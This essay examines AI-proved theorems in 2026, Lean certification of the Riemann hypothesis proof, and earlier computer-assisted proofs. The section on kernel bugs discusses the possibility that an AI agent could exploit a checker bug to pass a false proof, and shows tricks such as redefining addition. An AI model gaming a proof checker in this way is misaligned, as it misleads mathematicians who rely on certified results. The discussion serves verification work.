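# What a theorem is worth when an AI has proved it and no one can explain the proof

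## What did the Financial Times report, and what question does it raise?

In 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems proved mathematical statements that people had spent decades trying to prove. Mathematicians usually expect a proof to show them why a statement is true, as well as that it is true, but some of the new proofs are too long or too unfamiliar for them to have learned this yet. On 28 November 2026 the Financial Times reported on how this affects people who work with such results, including Dongryul Kim, a number theorist and research fellow in London.

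In October, OpenAI had released an AI-written proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in geometry. The case concerns abelian varieties with complex multiplication ("CM" for short), a family of unusually symmetric geometric objects. Kim told the newspaper that the proof had removed several technical difficulties from his own work, according to *Математики не смогли понять доказательства теорем века от ИИ* (Мамров, 2026), a summary of the report for the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Kim thought it was good, mathematically, to have the problem solved, but he was troubled by how it had happened. He did not know whether anyone understood the proof even now, and he felt that this put everyone in a very strange position.

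The headlines went further than Kim's remark. The title of that Russian summary means, roughly, that mathematicians could not understand AI's proofs of the theorems of the century, but Kim said only that he did not know whether anyone did. Still, he works close enough to the problem for a proof of it to change his own research, so he is more likely than most to have heard of someone who understands the proof.

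In the same report, Ana Caraiani, a professor of mathematics at Imperial College London, discussed a more famous result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (RH), a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, which he found with the company's AI, Claude. Caraiani called the proof in large part a victory of human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. She worried that AI companies were gaining influence over academic institutions and that this could widen inequality among researchers. She also said that knowing why something is true matters a great deal in mathematics, as well as knowing what is true. In her view, a mathematician's job has always been to build structures and try to understand them, largely as a way of understanding the universe, and not simply to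 prove results. Mamrov reports that Alpöge himself remarked on the oddness of a period in which answers often arrive before explanations.

Kim benefited from a proof that perhaps nobody can explain, while Caraiani thinks understanding is a large part of what mathematics is for. Both can be right, so it remains an open question how much a theorem is worth when an AI has proved it and no one can explain the proof. The answer depends on what a proof is supposed to provide.

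### Written proofs and formal proofs

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have some reason to believe but have not proved. Once someone proves it, it becomes a theorem. Fortune (2026) describes a proof as a chain of logical steps, each following from the last, that ends at the claim.

For example, we can prove that the product of two odd numbers is always odd. An odd number is one more than an even number, so any two odd numbers have the form 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their product is 4ab + 2a + 2b + 1, which equals 2(2ab + a + b) + 1. This is one more than an even number, so it is odd.

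This is an ordinary written proof. Its author assumes that the reader knows some algebra and can fill in the small steps, such as the rules for multiplying out brackets. Research papers leave out far more, because their readers are specialists. A great proof can run to hundreds of pages, and Fortune notes that experts may need months of explanation before they trust it. Mistakes still get through. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of checking proofs by computer, told Live Science that he took up the subject because he worried that human proofs were incomplete and incorrect, and that people were documenting their arguments badly.

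A formal proof spells out every step in a logical language with fixed rules, so that a program can check it. A formal proof that the product of two odd numbers is odd would start by defining n as odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. It would then give 2ab + a + b as the k for the product of 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and derive the required equation from the laws of arithmetic. The extra work seems excessive for a fact this simple, but in an argument of several hundred pages it means that nobody has to take on faith the steps an ordinary proof would omit.

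The software for this work is a proof assistant, which combines a language for writing formal proofs with a program that checks them. Lean is the most important one for the AI proofs of 2026. Proofs in Lean usually build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that people have already written in Lean.

An AI system can now write the formal proof as well. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes one such system, AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom. Researchers give it a problem in ordinary language. It translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. Human mathematicians then pair the formal proof with an academic explanation. The check doesn't depend on that explanation, so a proof can pass before anyone has written a version that a mathematician would want to read.

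### What the Riemann hypothesis states

RH concerns the zeta function, which starts out as the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to every complex number s except 1. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers, and RH states that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2. This matters because the zeros control how evenly the primes are spread: if RH holds, the number of primes up to x never strays from a standard smooth estimate by much more than the square root of x.

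There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the smooth estimate gives about 78,627. The error is about 130, well below 1,000, the square root of a million. People had long computed examples like this one, and all of them agreed with RH. No number of examples could prove it, because the hypothesis covers infinitely many zeros.

### Truth, grounds for trust, and explanation

Buzzard's example in Fortune helps distinguish the things a proof can give. If someone told him that 131 times 137 is four million, he said, he would not need a calculator to know that it was wrong, because both numbers are odd and the product of two odd numbers is never even.

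The correct answer is 17,947, and it was correct before anyone worked it out. A calculator that displays 17,947 gives its owner an excellent reason to believe the answer, because calculators have such a good record, but it doesn't show why the answer is what it is. The argument about odd numbers cannot produce 17,947, but it shows why the answer can't be four million, and it works for every other pair of odd numbers too. This argument matches Buzzard's description of understanding. He counts a result as understood when it fits in a person's head so comfortably that the person could rebuild it from the underlying idea.

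Theorems have the same three aspects. The truth of RH does not depend on Alpöge or Claude. If it is true now, it was true in 1859, when nobody could prove it. In November 2026, people's grounds for trusting it changed. A mathematician may trust a theorem because they have read the proof, because referees have read it, or because a program has checked the steps. In each case the theorem is equally true, and the mathematician may be equally entitled to use it.

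Mathematicians can cite papers they have never read because they can easily trust a result on someone else's word, but they can't come to understand it that way. If a colleague assures Kim that a proof is sound, Kim has more reason to rely on it, but he can't explain the theorem any better than before.

### Sorting the cases

Two questions follow, and it helps to ask them separately about each new proof: has anyone certified it, and can anyone explain it?

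"Certified" here means that a checker has accepted a formal proof and that people have confirmed that the formal statement matches the one they meant to prove. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written manuscripts at once, including the CM proof. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Even the formalized results were therefore not yet certified.

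The two questions can have different answers. Experts could follow the AI's argument from the beginning when OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. The company announced the disproof in May 2026 with comments from specialists, who called the method "clever" and "elegant", as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported. People who call an argument elegant have presumably followed it, and in this case their reading was itself a good reason to trust it.

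In OpenAI's September result, a group of 10,000 AI agents found that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". According to Quanta Magazine, a formal check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the proof. RH is in a similar position, with a certificate but not yet a full explanation.

Some proofs have neither a certificate nor an explanation that others can follow. AI did not create this category. In the summer of 2025, a proof by human mathematicians promised a way to classify many polynomial equations that mathematicians had been unable to classify for half a century. That December, Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that no one in algebraic geometry understood it yet. The CM Hodge proof is in much the same position for now, but nobody can ask its author to give a lecture course.

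The second question also has answers between yes and no. Live Science reports a remark that some papers have 20 authors who each understand one part, while nobody understands the whole. Such a paper has an explanation of sorts, divided among the 20 authors. Kim's doubt about the CM proof is more serious, because he could not say that even one person understood it.

### Where the two proofs stand

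*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that Alpöge posted a four-page announcement of the RH proof on 20 November and published the formal proof, an archive of 17 million lines of Lean, the same day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. A week later, Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет* (2026), another Russian account of the Financial Times report, still described the result as lacking wide recognition among scientists. That may be a fair description of the mood, but it wrongly makes RH sound as uncertain as the CM case.

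The CM case was still open in September 2026. *A holomorphic (2,2)-Theorem for Abelian varieties of CM-type* (2026) proves a related result and sets out what a proof of the Hodge conjecture for these varieties would still need. OpenAI's manuscript appeared within weeks, as one of 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of problems. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of those families, records that the CM proof had no Lean version as of 11 October. None of the manuscripts had gone through peer review, and OpenAI's catalogue of formalizations listed their review status as "unchecked".

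Xie describes the central device of the CM proof in a few lines and classes it as a new combination of known tools. This gives a specialist some idea of where to begin, but it falls well short of an explanation. An AI did the initial reading of each manuscript for the survey, which does not claim to verify the proofs.

There was reason to want a check. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues noted, three proofs in the release had already been withdrawn and 14 more had needed repairs, a rate they considered normal for mathematics at the frontier. Specialists had also begun to examine OpenAI's other work on the Hodge conjecture. *Rigidity, flexibility, and a sign error* (2026) discusses three OpenAI documents that try to prove cases of the conjecture through mirror symmetry, a correspondence between two kinds of geometry. According to the note, the general strategy is valid but replaces one hard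 problem with another. The CM proof, as Xie describes it, uses quite different machinery, so the note is not evidence against it. The note does show that checking an unformalized proof requires someone who knows the area to work through the argument.

Other mathematicians' references to the CM proof have changed. In October, *The Tate Conjecture for Ordinary Calabi-Yau Threefolds* (2026) mentioned neutrally that OpenAI had "released a manuscript" on the subject. By November, Broe and Jiang (2026) wrote in *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* that the CM case "was proved". Their bibliography gives the manuscript's title and year but no author. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists the same title among OpenAI preprints.

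That is a real sign of confidence from two specialists, but I would not lean on it too heavily.

A mention in a review of earlier work does not verify the AI proof, and the paper's own theorem does not appear to depend on that proof, because it relies on an earlier result by the mathematician Eyal Markman. Accounts of the Financial Times report, which came later in the same month, still treat the proof's correctness as an open question. Life.ru describes the proof as yet to be checked, and Век's *Математики не всегда понимают доказательства, которые находит ИИ* (2026) describes its correctness as not finally confirmed.

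Kim's very strange position therefore has two sources. He lacks an explanation of the theorem, as someone who relies on RH may too, and he lacks the assurance that a certificate gives. A Lean proof of the CM case would give him that assurance, and he could then rely on the theorem with far more confidence, but he still wouldn't know why it is true.

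## What does a computer check establish, and what could still be wrong?

Kim has no certificate for the CM proof, but the RH proof already has one. How much that certificate is worth depends on what people checked and how they checked it.

On 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, his blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The post set out four tests for claims that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it: the formal statement must be the right one, the code must compile, the code must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid. The tests matter most for AI-generated code, which can run to millions of lines that no person has read. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the RH proof passed all four.

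### The right statement

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the steps, can determine whether the proof establishes the statement, but not whether the statement is the one a mathematician had in mind.

Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

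This means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n does not equal c^n. In Lean, however, the natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a definition, because a definition can express a false statement. Nobody could prove it, but somebody could give a valid proof that it is false and then wrongly announce that Lean had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

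A theorem's name doesn't guarantee that the formal statement matches it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write down a complicated statement and call it "TheRiemannHypothesis".

For RH this test was fairly easy, because Mathlib already contained a definition that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It states that if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is 1 or has the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n. Since n can be 0, the numbers of that form are −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are exactly the zeros that RH leaves out. The definition also excludes 1 because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives the zeta function a value at 1, where it is normally undefined. A number theorist can read the definition in a few minutes.

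Other theorems are much harder to state. Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. By Buzzard's count, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

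The Hodge conjecture has a similar problem. One attempt to state it in Lean needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which did not yet have the necessary definitions. A formal proof of the CM case would probably need many of the same definitions. Kim would have to wait for someone to read them, even after a kernel had accepted the proof.

### Compiling the code and matching the statement

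When Lean compiles a file, it turns the author's instructions into a fully explicit proof and reports an error wherever it fails to do so. Compiling a large proof takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

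The RH proof is longer still, with 17 million lines in 175,187 files, or modules. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every module compiled without errors on the day of the announcement. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.

A file can compile and still not prove what it appears to prove. The following two lines are adapted from Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*:

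```
local instance myAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem wrong : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes Lean treat the plus sign as multiplication. The second proves "1 + 0 = 0", which is true under the new meaning because 1 times 0 is 0. The kernel makes no mistake. Rute noted that the usual checking tools passed the file and displayed the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. The trick is obvious in a two-line file but would be easy to miss among 17 million lines.

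The remedy is to write the intended statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and have a program compare it with the statement the proof establishes. In Rute's example, the separate file would use the ordinary plus sign, so the statements would differ and the comparison would fail. For RH, the communities ran this comparison with two independent tools, one called comparator. Both confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library is exactly Mathlib's statement of RH.

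An author could also cheat by declaring RH as an axiom and then "proving" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and Sutherland found that the RH proof depends only on the three standard ones, which most of Mathlib also uses. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second is the axiom of choice, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal.

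Alpöge's library has five main theorems, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH), which here means the Riemann hypothesis (RH) extended to every Dirichlet L-function, a family of functions related to the zeta function. The communities' certificate mentions only RH, but the comparison Sutherland ran covered all five theorems, and a second mathematician also checked them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to an explanation of why the Lean statements have the intended meaning. GRH therefore passes the same tests as RH, although its statement has had less scrutiny than Mathlib's definition of RH.

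### Checking the proof itself

The last test is whether the proof is valid, and several kernels checked this separately. Lean's kernel rechecked all 175,187 modules. Sutherland also ran nanoda, a kernel written by a different programmer in a different language, and it accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. A newer checker called con-leche accepted 1,468,418 declarations (individual definitions and theorems) in three minutes and 15 seconds. In Rubinstein's separate run, nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.

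A few results needed interpretation. The checker lean4lean reached its default step limit on five modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older copies of two checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof, but a current version of con-leche handled that definition. When Sutherland last updated the page on 20 November, some of the slower runs had not finished. The communities' statement the next day listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. Later that month, six kernels also accepted a much shorter version.

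Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same AI that had found the proof. The checks were less circular than this suggests, because Claude Code started the checking programs and collected their output, while the programs themselves determined whether the proof passed. Both mathematicians also published what others need to repeat the checks.

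### The kernel bugs of 2026

All of this depends on the kernels, and in the summer of 2026 people had good reason to worry about them. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was wrong, but both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

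In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explained that when the kernel processed a certain kind of nested definition, it could drop some of the user's inputs before checking them. By hiding an invalid expression in one of those inputs, a user could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", the statement that is false by definition. This is as bad as a kernel error can be, because any statement can be proved from "False", including both RH and its negation.

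Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report on 28 July. It was more troubling that nanoda had also accepted the proof. Nanoda did check the inputs that Lean's kernel had missed, but it had a separate bug, and the false proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week earlier, so a current copy would have caught the error. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

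The release notes for Lean (2026) describe another kernel bug, fixed on 22 July, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, so people who used comparator were safe. The Collatz bug was more serious because it worked even against comparator, according to the notes for Lean (2026) a week later.

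Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who helped to create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, is sceptical of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He prefers an older design in which the programming language allows only the rules of logic to create a theorem, so nobody needs to store an enormous proof for someone else to recheck.

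Two days later, de Moura reported evidence on the other side. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had used an AI to search Lean's kernel and found more mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from published false theorems, so they don't quite supply the case that Paulson was missing, but they do show that a second kernel can catch errors in the first.

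In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, gives two reasons why kernel bugs became more worrying that year. AI systems had become very good at finding them. They were also writing much longer proofs, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the harder work of proving the theorem. Breitner considers this concern theoretical because he has not seen an agent do it unless someone asked it to. I don't think the concern was silly, because an agent could easily hide a trick in a proof of 17 million lines, and Kumar had shown that a trick could work.

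Another bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version that compiled the RH proof. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed that it let Lean accept a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the fault was in a function that splits strings of text, not in the kernel. The bug would be alarming if people had relied on that version alone, but nanoda is a separate program written in Rust, and Sutherland's instructions build con-leche with Lean 4.36.0, which came after the fix.

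### A checker with its own proof

Adding more kernels makes a shared mistake less likely, but each new kernel may have bugs too. Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reported in October that Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof about con-leche translates Lean into set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Each statement in Lean corresponds to a set, and a proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. The statement "False" corresponds to the empty set, which has no members. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a translation of this kind. Con-leche therefore can't accept a proof of "False", because that proof would correspond to a member of the empty set.

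Breitner had first tried a more direct approach. Starting on 30 July, he worked with Claude on a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use, and he gave it up. Con-leche avoids that extra work because its proof covers the program once and for all. It can check the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

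The proof covers con-leche's code, but a computer can't run that code until a compiler has translated it into machine instructions, and the compiler could have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. Rust has its own compiler, which is very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's.

This is still circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. But a false proof of RH would be accepted only if the official kernel had wrongly accepted the proof about con-leche and con-leche contained a real error. The RH proof would also have to exploit that error and still pass nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel. Nobody can rule this out completely, but I find it much less plausible than a few referees missing a gap in a long paper.

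### What people must still trust

Con-leche's guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, meaning that no contradiction can be derived from its axioms. Lean uses a different foundation, called type theory. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Thomas Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that connects the two. Standard set theory can be translated into the kind of type theory that Lean uses, and a version of that type theory can be translated back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Few mathematicians worry about those axioms, and a contradiction in them would cast doubt on much more than RH.

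People also have to trust their computers. The documentation for comparator on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists the operating system and the hardware among the things a user has to trust. A fault in one machine could produce a wrong answer, but many people have checked the RH proof on different machines, and the same fault is unlikely to have affected all of them.

The definitions could still be wrong. According to the Lean manual, a check is meaningful only if one believes that the formal statement has its intended meaning. No program can check this, because the intended meaning is in people's heads. There can be indirect evidence, though. Mathlib contains a proof that its zeta function has the correct value at 2, π²/6, and a badly wrong definition would probably have made that proof fail. Someone who understands the zeta function still has to read the definition and agree with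 it, and several such people have done so for the Riemann hypothesis.

### OpenAI's October release

In OpenAI's release of 6 October, by contrast, nobody had run all of these tests on many of the papers. Human readers could not keep up with the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

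OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised to add more. A catalogue by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes the company's warning about the rest: "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Buzzard looked at what the Lean code covered. About 45% of the papers came with some code, but for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers even that an impressive achievement. As Xena points out, OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem in every case. A reader could still easily assume that it did, because "comes with Lean code" sounds like "Lean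 has checked it".

For many of the other papers, nobody had finished the four tests by mid-November. Buzzard had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

The known errors were in papers without Lean code. Buzzard attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error, a plus where there should have been a minus or the reverse. This record is weak evidence for the value of Lean. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, so a single error was more likely than not to turn up among them anyway. The way the checking works is a better argument. A formal check catches a sign error because the equation with the wrong sign is false and the kernel will not accept a proof of it.

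The missing certificates, including one for the CM case, may arrive soon. Formal proofs used to take years of human labour, but Hales recounts that Anthropic's AI wrote the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### What a certificate leaves out

The certificate for RH gives mathematicians better grounds for believing it than they have for most of the theorems they use, which typically have only an author and a few referees to vouch for them. Several independent kernels have accepted the RH proof, one of those kernels has itself been proved reliable, and experts have agreed on what the statement means.

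But none of this explains why RH is true. The complete proof that Sutherland published for checking takes up about 61.6 gigabytes. When nanoda checked it, the program finished with "exit 0", the usual code for a run without errors. It would have finished with the same code whether the proof relied on a single idea or on a million separate cases. The communities that certified the proof ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

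## Has mathematics lived with proofs like this before?

Mathematicians have relied for decades on proofs that nobody could check by hand from beginning to end. Some involved more cases than a person could work through, and one filled thousands of pages written by about a hundred authors. People eventually found good reasons to trust most of these proofs, but full explanations were much harder to find.

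### The four colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border have different colours. Francis Guthrie proposed it in 1852, after colouring a map of the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it at the University of Illinois in 1976, and it became the first major theorem proved with extensive help from a computer.

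The plan of their proof doesn't require a computer. They replace each region with a point and draw a line between two points if the regions share a border. Then they add more lines until every face of the drawing is a triangle. Extra lines can only make the colouring harder, so it is enough to show that four colours suffice for these triangulated maps. They suppose that some of these maps need five colours, take one with the fewest points, and show that this smallest counterexample can't exist.

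Suppose the smallest counterexample had a point with only three neighbours. You could remove that point, colour the rest with four colours because it is smaller, and then put the point back in a colour that none of its neighbours use. The whole map would then be coloured with four colours, which is impossible for a counterexample, so the smallest counterexample has no such point.

A point with four neighbours takes more work when the neighbours have four different colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in order around the point. We start at the red neighbour and follow every path that uses only red and blue points. If no path reaches the blue neighbour, we swap red and blue on all of them. The red neighbour turns blue, which frees red for the missing point. If a path does reach the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so the same swap works with green and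 yellow instead. Mathematicians call a pattern reducible if an argument of this kind shows that a smallest counterexample can't contain it.

Alfred Kempe, who invented the colour swap, published a proof in 1879 that used it for points with five neighbours as well. That would have been enough, because every triangulated map has a point with five neighbours or fewer. If each point has a charge equal to 6 minus its number of neighbours, the charges always add up to 12, so at least one of them is positive. This total follows from Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of points, lines and faces. But Kempe's argument for five neighbours was wrong, and Percy Heawood found the mistake 11 years later.

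Instead of the single point with five neighbours, Appel and Haken used a long list of larger patterns, called configurations. They had to show that the list was unavoidable, meaning that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of the configurations, and that each configuration was reducible, meaning that a smallest counterexample could not contain it. Together these imply that there is no smallest counterexample, and so the theorem is true.

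They showed that the list was unavoidable by discharging, a technique that *Acyclic List Colouring Locally Planar Graphs* (2024) traces to Wernicke in the early 1900s and to Heinrich Heesch, who systematized it in the 1960s. Fixed rules move charge between nearby points without changing the total of 12, so some point must end up with a positive charge. The last step is to check that the surroundings of any such point contain a configuration from the list.

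The computer tested whether each configuration was reducible, which meant accounting for every possible colouring of the ring of points around it. Appel and Haken used rings of up to 14 points, according to *An unavoidable set of D-reducible configurations* (2009). A ring of 14 points has 4,782,972 colourings, or about 200,000 if you ignore which colour is which. The original list had 1,834 configurations, later cut to 1,482, and testing them took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

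The best-known mistake in the proof was in the discharging, which people had checked by hand, although critics mostly worried about the computer. The hand check filled over 400 pages of microfiche, and Haken's daughter Dorothea helped with it. Ulrich Schmidt later went through about 40% of this part for a master's thesis and found the error, which was significant. Appel and Haken corrected it in a book in 1989.

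Some mathematicians did not accept the result as a proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that it was not surveyable, meaning no competent person could take it in and check it as a whole. Others accepted it but were disappointed. Ian Stewart complained that the answer appeared as "a kind of monstrous coincidence".

The grounds for trusting the four colour theorem became much stronger over time. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a proof with 633 configurations. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) reports that this proof cut the number of discharging rules from 487 to 32. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, so people no longer had to trust the separate programs that had tested the cases. According to the same paper, Gonthier's proof ended all doubt about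 the theorem.

Every correct proof of the four colour theorem still uses a computer, as Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues note in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026). Their own list of more than 8,200 configurations is longer than any before it because they prove something stronger. They show that the number of places where a map can be reduced grows in proportion to the size of the map, which leads to a much faster way of finding a colouring.

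Inoue and colleagues want people to read and understand everything in their proof except the running of the programs. They add that no human needs to look at the configurations. The programs must handle more than 2^100 possible neighbourhoods, which they sort into groups, and a machine with 256 cores finishes the work in a couple of hours. Fifty years after Appel and Haken, people understand very well why a suitable list of configurations would prove the theorem, but they still know that such a list exists only because a computer has checked it.

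### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the one supermarkets usually use to stack oranges (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). That arrangement fills about 74% of the space. The conjecture was plausible, but a proof has to rule out every other arrangement, including all the irregular ones.

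László Fejes Tóth worked out a strategy for proving the Kepler conjecture and eventually suggested using computers. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the original proof as a long mathematical text with three major pieces of computer code. The text reduces the infinite problem to a finite one, in which a graph records how the balls near a given ball could be arranged in a counterexample. One piece of code lists all the graphs that need checking. Another solves optimization problems, called linear programs, to show that none of these graphs gives a real counterexample. The third proves the inequalities about distances and angles that the argument needs.

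The referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on the proof and found no gap. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they had run out of ways to check it and could not certify all of it. The full proof did not appear in print until 2006.

In January 2003, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof, rather than wait for a better verdict. A conference in Hanoi in 2009 turned it into a large international collaboration. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes the result, which combines two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. A computer could check the main argument in about five hours, but that argument relied on three much heavier computations, which the team verified separately. Hales estimates the total effort at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

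Flyspeck removed the referees' remaining doubt but did not make the theorem any easier to explain. A reader of Hales's text can learn why it is enough to examine a finite list of arrangements, but the reason given for why none of them is denser than the greengrocer's stacking is that a computer checked them all.

### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s or earlier, Ronald Graham asked whether you could colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, and he offered a prize for the answer.

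Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that you can't colour every positive integer red or blue without making all three numbers in some Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) the same colour. A colouring that avoids this exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

The first half of that result is easy to check, because a short program can go through a list of 7,824 colours and confirm that no triple is all red or all blue. Proving the second half means ruling out every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825, and there are 2^7825 of them, a number with 2,356 digits.

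The team translated the problem into logic. Each number gets a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. For the triple 3, 4, 5, at least one of the three variables must be true and at least one must be false, and the other triples give similar pairs of conditions. A program called a SAT solver searches for values that satisfy all the conditions at once, or proves that there are none. People designed the rules for splitting the problem into easier cases, and the solver solved those cases on 800 processor cores in about two days.

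The resulting proof took up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone could reconstruct the proof and check it. Later that year, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) described a second check using a formally verified program. The new run split the problem into a million cases. Confirming that these covered every possibility took 12 minutes, and confirming that each case was impossible took 2,608 days of processor time, spread over many processors. The result still depended on the problem being translated correctly into logic, but that translation is short enough for a person to read.

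There are excellent grounds for trusting this theorem but almost no explanation of why it is true. The proof contains no general reason why the limit is 7,825. Of the older examples, this one is closest to the worry about AI proofs. But people knew exactly what kind of proof they were asking for, and nobody expected to learn much from reading the proof's individual cases, so the question of whether anyone understood it hardly arose.

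### The classification of finite simple groups

A proof can also become too large for its readers without any help from a computer. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which is about symmetry. A cube, for example, has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, and these form a group. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes, and the classification lists every finite simple group. Most belong to infinite families. The largest of the 26 exceptions, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements.

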